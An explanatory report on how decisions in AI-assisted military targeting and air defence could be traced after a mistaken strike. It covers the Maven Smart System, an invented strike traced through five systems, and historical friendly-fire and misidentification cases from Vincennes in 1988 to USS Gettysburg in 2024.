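# Tracing Decisions in AI-Assisted Targeting and Threat Assessment

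## How a strike is decided and what a record of it would show

Armed forces decide what to attack through a series of checks shared among many people, and software now does part of the work at almost every one. Programs store what analysts know about a site, mark vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, summarise intelligence reports and carry requests for permission up the chain of command. Most are decision-support systems, which analyse data and give people assessments or recommendations but do not fire weapons. After a strike on the wrong building or a missile launch at the wrong aircraft, an investigator has to trace the decision back through all of these programs.

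The investigator needs a decision trace for that, meaning linked records that let them reconstruct who or what contributed to the decision, when, and using which information. An audit log is narrower, a time-stamped record of what users and software did in one system. A strike can leave good audit logs in several systems without leaving a decision trace, because there may be no way to link the logs.

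### From nomination to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual on targeting, describes how a planned strike is decided. A command or agency first nominates a building, a person or a piece of equipment as a target. Analysts then open an electronic folder and record the target's location, its function and what an attack on it might achieve. Much of this information comes from a target database, the authoritative list of sites and what analysts believe each one to be. In 2018 the US database was the Modernized Integrated Database, which continuously copied its contents between hundreds of nodes on networks with different levels of secrecy.

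The next step is validation, which checks that a nominated target is what the folder describes and that the law permits an attack on it. US practice splits this check in two. Intelligence agencies can first "vet" the target by judging whether the analysts have characterised it correctly. The commander may skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) advise against it, and does not have to accept the agencies' judgment. A validation board or similar body then considers whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. An investigator who finds a target marked "validated" can therefore conclude that someone judged the attack lawful, but not necessarily that anyone outside the original team rechecked what the target was.

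Trained staff also estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian property that each suitable weapon would probably cause. A commander considers this estimate along with other factors when deciding whether to strike, and cases above a set level of concern go to the Secretary of Defense or the president. Approval is an authorised person's permission to strike. In a planned campaign the commander normally approves a prioritised list, so a single approval can cover many targets. Units then receive their orders, crews plan and carry out the attack, and analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

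*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that for air strikes the process takes about 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying, and that the target list closes 36 hours before the flying starts. Staffs have recently done much of the list-building in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list (the list of protected places such as hospitals and schools) and another works from last night's copy, the site can stay on the strike list, even when no AI is involved.

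Three days is too long for fleeting targets, such as a rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, so US doctrine has a shorter sequence for them: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means locating the object precisely and identifying it. The "target" step includes validation, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the approval. A single aircraft that carries both cameras and missiles may complete the whole sequence, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The checks are still formally required, but fewer offices take part, so there are probably fewer separate records for an investigator to compare.

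A reconstruction that starts with the officer who approved the strike may miss an earlier error. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that although force is used against the target during the mission, the decision to use it can originate earlier, when a command sets its objectives or when analysts build the target list.

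### The parallel chain in air defence

The crew of a warship or missile battery under threat works through a similar chain in minutes or seconds. Radar detects an object, and software opens a track, a running record of the object's number, position, course and identity. If several radars report the same aircraft, software or operators have to work out which reports belong together. The object is then identified by sight, by its electronic emissions or by "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which sends a coded query and waits for a coded reply. The crew then makes a threat assessment, judging whether the object is hostile and how urgent the danger is. An authorized officer permits the engagement, a launcher fires, and the crew watches for the result.

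The weak points differ from those of a planned strike, where the target's identity usually rests on a database entry that may be years old. Here it rests on very recent sensor data that the system has attached to a track number. If radar loses the aircraft, the crew may have to locate and identify it again. If a track number passes from one aircraft to another, the second aircraft can be given the first one's identity.

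The human decision may also come well before the shot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Patriot (a land-based missile system) and Aegis (its counterpart on warships) could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically as early as the 1980s, once operators had switched on the automatic mode. To trace the decision behind such an engagement, a reviewer would look in the log for the change of mode and who ordered it.

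### Where algorithms enter: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and its main developer is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieces together a description of the system from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces onto one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

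Maven is closer to a set of tools than to the single AI people often describe, and different tools matter at different steps of a strike.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in video and satellite images; language models look for patterns across thousands of detections | Analysts review the labels and select a target |
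| Validation | Language-model tools answer questions about documents that users upload | Analysts check identity; lawyers and commanders check legality |
| Collateral damage estimate | The map brings in data on civilian populations; weapon-matching programs work from target and munition data | Trained staff make the estimate |
| Approval | Workflow software carries the request up the chain of command | An authorised officer permits or refuses the strike |
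| Engagement | An algorithm ranks available aircraft or guns by time, distance and fuel; Maven passes the order to the Army's artillery command system | A user picks the weapon and orders the strike |
| Damage assessment | Sensor feeds show the result, and Maven stores the assessment | Analysts judge the damage |

Even "the vision model" can refer to several models. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven with at least 21 companies. At times several vendors supplied competing vision models for the same task. Developers tested and released software in 90-day cycles, and a contractor added and dropped companies along the way. Users could choose which algorithms to run, and operators sometimes switched one off when its accuracy fell. In one case, soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse when the weather changed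 and had the developers improve it. This looks like sensible practice, but it means an investigator can learn rather little from "Maven detected a launcher" without knowing the vendor, the release and whether the tool was on.

The Kentucky National Guard describes an artillery brigade in the Middle East that used Maven together with a separate search-and-targeting tool from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government.

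Another layer of Palantir software provides access to the language models. CSIS lists tools for analysing uploaded documents, for creating interactive assistants, and for building and releasing language-model functions without writing code. The underlying model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon reportedly used through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out that year over limits on Claude's use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from it within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. Anyone tracing a strike made during such a changeover would need to establish which model answered an analyst's question.

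Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, in the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. CSIS estimates about 80,000 users a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claimed growth rate.

In the best-known claim about its speed, Probasco wrote that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The evidence came from exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Her team interviewed participants and watched one development exercise. She does not specify the measure on which the two cells were equal, and she gives no rate of mistaken identifications, so the figure describes staffing and throughput, not accuracy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later repeated the claim with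 less qualification, as work that 20 people "accomplished" in 2022.

Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Wartime figures count targets struck rather than decisions, and are harder to interpret. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which it calls ten times what was possible before. A school in Minab was among the places US forces hit. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed, and Al-Monitor describes its own statement that the software played a central role as an assumption.

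### What a decision trace has to hold

Traceability is the property of having such a trace, and in discussions of military AI it is easily confused with explainability and accountability. Explainability concerns why a model produced a particular output. Accountability concerns who must answer for the result, in law or in a disciplinary process. Any of the three can exist without the others. A complete trace may show that a vision model labelled a warehouse as a depot at 09:02 and that an officer relied on the label, without showing why the model chose that label. Engineers might be able to explain the label fully, including how a shadow misled the model, even if there is no record of whether anyone looked at it. And a commander can be answerable for a strike that left no usable records.

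A usable trace needs at least the following:

- The version of the data. Which copy of the database entry did the software read, and which image? This depends on provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data and every change made to it.
- The version of the model and its settings, such as the confidence score below which it draws no box. Without them nobody can attempt a replay, which means running the system again with the same version, inputs and settings to reproduce what it showed at the time.
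- The output, including the candidates that it ranked lower.
- What the screen displayed. A filter, a closed panel or a page that has not refreshed can all make this different from the output.
- The person's action and the authority behind it. "Approved" means little without the officer's role and the delegation that allowed it.
- A common clock, or at least a known offset between the clocks of the different systems.

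Some of this was routine before Maven existed. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a target folder carries the date of its last update, the serial numbers of its source reports and the result of any vetting by each agency. In a made-up sample, the imagery agency agrees to a target but wants an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic relabelled "Recreation Area" and included among the collateral damage concerns. An investigator would want to find a remark like that. If a commander restricts attacks on a target, the entry must record who imposed the restriction, when, why, for how long and who may lift it. Only accounts with the right code can change the protected part of the database, and other users have to file a change request.

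These are decent rules for provenance, but the folder's standard headings cover the target, the weapons and the damage, with none for a model's version or what an analyst's screen displayed. The 2018 doctrine shows some awareness of this difficulty in an appendix on automation, which warns that a user may receive weather data directly from another machine without knowing whether a specialist has reviewed it, and may then make a decision based on expired information.

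### An invented strike through five systems

In this invented example, a command bombs a building at 10:05 a.m. Entry 4471 in the command's target database lists the building as a military vehicle depot, but it turns out to be a food warehouse.

| System | What its own log contains | Link that an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | Entry 4471, "military vehicle depot", dated March 2023; a correction to "food warehouse", published at 09:20 on the day | The version of the entry that each other system copied, and when |
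| Detection model | Version 5.1, threshold 0.60; three "military trucks" in one drone image at 09:02, with scores of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.63 | The image number and the detection numbers, tied to entry 4471 |
| Ranking tool | 4471 in sixth place out of 140 at 09:10, from a copy of the database that it took at 02:00 | The detection numbers and the entry version behind the ranking |
| Language-model assistant | An analyst's question at 09:14 and a short answer describing "an active depot" | The documents that it retrieved, and a number for the answer |
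| Approval software | "4471 approved", with an officer's name and role, at 09:31 | The ranking and the answer on the officer's screen, and the mission number of the aircraft |

Each log may be accurate and still leave open whether the officer approved the strike in spite of the correction. By the timestamps, the approval came eleven minutes after the correction. But if the approval software's clock ran fifteen minutes fast, the officer acted at 09:16, four minutes before the correction existed. If the clock was right, the officer may still have been looking at a page that loaded at 09:12 and never refreshed. An investigator would need the clock offset and a record of what was on the officer's screen to tell whether the findings point to the officer or the software.

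The officer relied on the database entry, the ranking and the assistant's answer, which all seemed to agree. If the assistant had paraphrased the 2023 entry and the ranking tool had used the same entry, all three came from one old source. Only the links between the systems would show this.

The trucks were delivery lorries. At a threshold of 0.70, the model would have boxed one of them instead of three, and the site might have ranked too low to be noticed. An investigator could test this by replaying the case with version 5.1 of the model, but that version may not have been kept, since a new one is released every 90 days.

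A full chain would be longer than this, with eight hand-offs: intelligence report to database, database to detection model, detection model to ranking tool, ranking tool to assistant, assistant to approval software, approval software to tasking order, tasking order to aircraft, and aircraft to damage assessment. If each hand-off independently preserved its link 95% of the time, the chance of a complete chain would be 0.95^8, or about 66%. At 400 strikes a day, roughly 135 would have at least one broken link. To get complete chains 95% of the time, each hand-off would have to preserve its link about 99.4% of the time.

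The 95% figure is assumed for illustration, and the multiplication treats link failures as independent. Real failures probably cluster, since a network outage could break several links in one strike and none in others. Depending on how the failures overlap, the share of complete chains could range from 60%, if no two fell on the same strike, to 95%, if they all fell on the same strikes. Even when a link is broken, both logs may still exist, and an investigator with enough time can sometimes match them by hand using coordinates and approximate times.

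## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Vincennes carried the Aegis air-defence system, whose computers recorded the engagement on tape second by second. The crew told their captain that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing, and even with the tapes, investigators could not fully explain why.

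*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) combined the tapes with logs and testimony from three American ships into a single timeline. Rear Admiral William Fogarty was a staff officer at US Central Command. The Secretary of Defense approved his report on 19 August 1988.

### From take-off to impact

Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and the cruiser had been shooting at them since 06:43 Greenwich time. The crew also knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and that intelligence officers expected some kind of attack over the 4 July weekend.

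Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The radar on Vincennes detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran. The airliner's transponder, which answers "identification, friend or foe" queries, was sending the civilian code 6760. The identification supervisor looked at an airline timetable but did not match the flight to it.

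**06:49 to 06:50.** The crew began radio warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. The supervisor then announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit because a readout at his console had shown a military reply, "Mode II, code 1100". The crew associated this code with Iranian F-14s. Someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, though the Aegis computers still held only the civilian code for this aircraft. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

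**06:51.** Captain William Rogers's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that Vincennes would shoot at 20 miles. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

**06:52 to 06:53.** Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. At 16 miles, it was at 11,230 feet and climbing, according to the tapes. Around this time, Rogers began to hear that it was losing height and gaining speed. The reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the commanders.

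At 06:54:05, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet. The airliner was inside its assigned air corridor.

The pilot never answered the warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency, and called the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous. Vincennes had identified the aircraft in its warnings by course, speed and altitude. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, included the aircraft's transponder code in a last warning at 06:53.

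### The tapes against the crew's memory

| Range (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | A tracking operator: 12,000 feet, the highest it reached |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | The combat systems coordinator: 10,300 feet |
| 15 | About 11,000 feet | The tactical information coordinator: 11,000 feet; an air controller: 7,700 feet |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | The tactical information coordinator: 10,000 feet and falling; the tracking operator: 7,800 feet |

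The recollections were too high early on and too low at the end, which together make a descent.

Fogarty trusted the tapes over the conflicting accounts, with good reason. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, under a documented chain of custody, and engineers there copied everything except a small part of one non-critical tape. The tapes held two separate measurements of the airliner's altitude, one from the ship's radar and one from the airliner's transponder, and both rose steadily. Crew members on Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing.

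Several sailors still sincerely remembered a descent. After the hearings closed, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is the same mismatch it is meant to explain.

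Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had read out ranges and his listeners had mistaken them for altitudes. At 06:54 the aircraft was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, so a countdown of "eleven, ten, nine" could easily have sounded like a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

He traced one false memory more convincingly. The ship's air control supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Other sailors gave the same figure in their statements. It also appeared in the official message that Vincennes sent more than nine hours after the shooting, which described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. By then the ship's written report contradicted the tapes.

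The conflict over the military code is different because the tapes and the supervisor could both be right. The Aegis computers stored an identification reply only when they could attach it to a track. The supervisor's readout displayed replies from the area he had last pointed it at, and it did not follow an aircraft he had selected. He had pointed it at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that morning, so the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. An investigator with only the tapes might have concluded that the supervisor had imagined the code.

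### What the tapes left out

The tapes recorded individual button presses. They show, for example, that one operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times while a colleague struggled with the steps to authorise it. But Fogarty's analysts could not extract data from the display system used by the three most senior people in the room: the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the officer directing the surface battle. As a result, there was no record of what those three had selected on their consoles.

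Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. His large screen could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on his adviser, who relied on the coordinator. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote in an endorsement of the report that a glance at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

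Those people spoke over internal circuits 15 and 16, neither of which is on Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship was recording. The wording and timing of the most important reports are therefore known largely from memory.

According to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the coordinator testified that he had reported falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine. The tapes show the airliner at 12 miles at 06:54:00, closing at 380 knots, or about a mile every nine and a half seconds. It would have reached 11 miles at about 06:54:09, four seconds after Rogers turned the key. The ranges are rounded, so the margin could be smaller or larger, but on this testimony the coordinator's report came too late to influence the decision. Crowe nevertheless placed the first report between 15 and 12 miles, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and the adviser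 remembered hearing such reports throughout the previous minute. The tapes cannot resolve the conflict because they recorded the aircraft's position but not what the coordinator said.

### Two numbers for one aircraft

American and British ships in the area shared their radar tracks over a data link, Link 11, on which each aircraft was supposed to have one number. On that morning:

1. At 06:47, Vincennes reported the airliner on the link as track 4474.
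2. At 06:48, Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The software on Vincennes recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft, adopted 4131 and sent a message dropping 4474.
3. At 06:51, the British destroyer Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east, as track 4474.
4. At 06:52, Manchester left the link. An operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Forty seconds later the number disappeared from the ship's system.

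Anyone on Vincennes who had written down or memorised the old number could therefore have asked about the airliner and received accurate data on another aircraft. *The Fog of War*, by Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, describes this mix-up. In his account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet on its way down to an aircraft carrier. Cox treats the mix-up as the source of the false report, and so as part of the cause.

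Fogarty found that no two aircraft had carried the track number 4131 during the engagement and concluded that "a LINK-11 track crossover problem did not occur". But this finding is too narrow to settle the question Cox raises, because the number that moved between aircraft was 4474.

The speed is the best evidence for Cox's account. In Fogarty's timeline the airliner never flies faster than 385 knots, yet the identification supervisor remembered 445 knots, very close to the speed of the other aircraft. The altitude fits less well, because the operator who called up 4474 would have seen 11,900 feet.

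The mix-up explanation has other difficulties. Fogarty's chronology contains no question from Rogers about 4474. The coordinator remembered the change to 4131 happening while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least seems to have known the new number. And 4474 had left the ship's system by about 06:53:45, the time Fogarty gives for the first wrong altitudes on the internal circuit. A mix-up would have had to happen earlier, at around 06:52, which is when a few operators remembered the aircraft starting to descend.

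The number was certainly reused, but there is no proof that this affected Rogers. Data from his console could have shown whether he had called up the old number. Outside readers knew less in 1988, because the censored version of Fogarty's report omitted the entries on the number's change and reuse. It kept the opinion that no crossover had occurred and the unexplained line about an operator looking at 4474.

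### Blame, and the arguments about it

Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable, and recommended no disciplinary action. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. Crist rejected the recommendation against discipline and gave one officer an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not adequately checking the information he passed to the captain.

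Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that it had "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had used its data alone. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Both men still asked for design changes. Fogarty wanted the option to show altitude on the large screens and an identification readout that followed the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew made its errors on identification and altitude, so it seems fair to count the design among the causes even though nothing broke.

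Critics inside the Navy focused on how Rogers had got into the fight. Cox reports that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role, and that he crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders while pursuing the gunboats. The admiral who gave him permission to fire on them did not know where the ship was. Crowe told reporters that Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. The fuller version of the report does record the crossing. Fogarty still found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. The rules Fogarty cites allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters while the threat remained imminent.

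David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, had less sophisticated equipment than Vincennes but judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course and the absence of any fighter radar signal. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes him realising afterwards that track 4131 "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". According to Cox, Carlson did not share his assessment at the time because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

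Crowe replied to such criticism that no sensor had given clear proof that the aircraft was not an F-14. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile", and an attacker could have used a civilian code and a civilian air corridor as cover. This argument has some merit, given the time available. But by the same reasoning, hardly any reading on the ship's displays could have saved the airliner, which leaves the purpose of the displays unclear.

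President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened, before any inquiry, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. The officers who reviewed the report never agreed on how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information would have determined the decision.

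## Friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries in 2003 and by USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews saw false information on their screens, whereas the computers on Vincennes had held the airliner's true altitude while the crew believed a false one. The Patriot software labelled two friendly jets as incoming missiles, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The Army shot down both, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries Aegis as Vincennes did, shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Nothing in the published findings suggests that machine learning played a part in any of these incidents. Much of what went wrong happened between systems that may each have been recording correctly.

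### The Tornado on 22 March 2003

The Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The software classified a track as an anti-radiation missile using fixed criteria, including how the track moved and whether it failed to answer an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) query.

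Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, the jet's flight profile met the Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the display showed one heading straight for the battery crew. The crew queried the track and got no response. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

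The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board judged that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The crew also had little to check the symbol against, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no full picture of the airspace. The board thought that a full picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

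IFF failed on both the battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because the battery lacked proper links to headquarters. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the mission. It concluded that the power supply had most likely failed without warning the crew. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the entire transponder.

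The track descended like a missile and did not reply, so a battery's log could have been accurate on both points and still have misled an investigator. A battery gets no reply from an enemy missile, a friendly jet with a broken transponder, or a friendly jet whose code the battery does not have. The transponder may also have jammed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that said this had happened in earlier tests and exercises because so many units were querying transponders at once. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs records from the aircraft as well as the battery.

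A British Rapier missile unit regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft but did not report the Tornado or log a fault. If the unit recorded only failures, the lack of an entry could mean that the transponder had passed or that nobody had checked it. Logging passes too would have helped the board work out when the fault began.

### The Navy F/A-18 eleven days later

Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's jet as he was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. This time the aircraft was mistaken for a tactical ballistic missile. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a battery passed its mistaken track to the Information Coordination Center, which coordinates several batteries, and the center then designated the track as a missile.

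Operators at two batteries identified the aircraft as a missile. An investigator would want to know whether each battery's radar produced that label independently or whether one battery received it from the other through the coordination centre. A copied label would add no evidence, though on a screen it could look like independent confirmation.

The public learned little about the cause. According to a reworded online copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the summary from US Central Command did not explain how they had done so or why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The summary took more than 20 months to appear. An official told Ricks that the head of Central Command, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, and that she did not know its outcome.

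### What the 2003 inquiries had to work with

The British board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. US Army investigators were working in parallel and shared information openly, and the board said its account would have been less accurate without them. The board did not list recordings from the battery's computers among its evidence. It may have received their contents through the Army, but in that case it was relying on what the Army chose to share.

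The board blamed no individual and named eight contributory factors. One was the software's classification criteria. Three concerned identification and communication: the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures and the Tornado's transponder. The other four were firing doctrine and training, the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

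These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. The finding about the criteria is solid because an engineer can compare them with the recorded flight path. The board inferred the transponder fault from the missing replies, after ruling out external damage and a navigator switching the equipment off. The finding that a wider air picture would have helped is a judgment about what the crew would have done, and no log could confirm it.

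Central Command gave a simpler account of the same event. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the British aircraft's transponder failed, which led the Patriot system to misidentify it, and that investigators found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. On the same day Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the American battery's misidentification of the aircraft and that the transponder was one of several contributory factors. The facts in the two statements are compatible, but each puts the other country's equipment first in explaining the event.

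The Defense Science Board had the widest access. Between August 2003 and April 2004, it heard from the Army and Air Force investigations, Patriot's manufacturer Raytheon, Central Command and independent analysts. One briefing covered only the data sources from the war, and another reassessed the F/A-18 case. The list of briefings includes no session with the crews who fired. The full report is classified, but its public summary states that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

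In the summary, the board is more confident about general weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software for this were "simply not there". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

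With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that there could have been millions of occasions for one of them to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, and the software mislabelled one in a million, it would have produced two false missiles. That error rate is excellent by most standards, but with nine real missiles, two of the eleven "missiles" on the screen, or 18%, would have been friendly jets. This matters when judging the crews, because a crew told only how reliable the software was would have had no reason to expect such odds.

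The board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training. This seems right for the war the board studied, though a crew facing thirty missiles at once would have less time to use the extra control.

### USS Gettysburg on 22 December 2024

Gettysburg was part of the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen, and it ran air defence for the whole group. The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* notes that it was the most heavily redacted of four reports on the deployment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote its findings on the equipment:

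| System | What it should do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Query an aircraft and show its coded reply | Intermittent faults: out-of-date replies, missing encrypted replies, replies that did not match shared tracks |
| Link 16 | Exchange tracks by radio; each aircraft also reports its own position and identity | Degraded for weeks; down that evening from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT; a fault affecting the aircraft's self-reports |
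| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Combine radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track | IFF replies failed to match its tracks |
| The ship's SPY-1 radar | Detect and follow aircraft and missiles | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shooting |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | Watch the airspace from above | Radar problems |

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units, including identification and mutual tracking. But according to The Washington Times (2025), the shift in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They therefore treated a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, when it was at least partly evidence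 of a fault on their own ship.

The crew already had a poor idea of who was in the air because of how that day's strikes on Yemen were planned. Gettysburg took no part in the planning, and only some of the units involved received the air-defence brief. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders switched more of the strike jets to defending against drones and missiles. The change surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object. As the jets came back, some messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air were labelled "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

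Gettysburg fired first at an F/A-18 tanker on its approach to the carrier, then at a second F/A-18 that the tanker had just refuelled. It fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December (22 December local time). The tanker's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The ship also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

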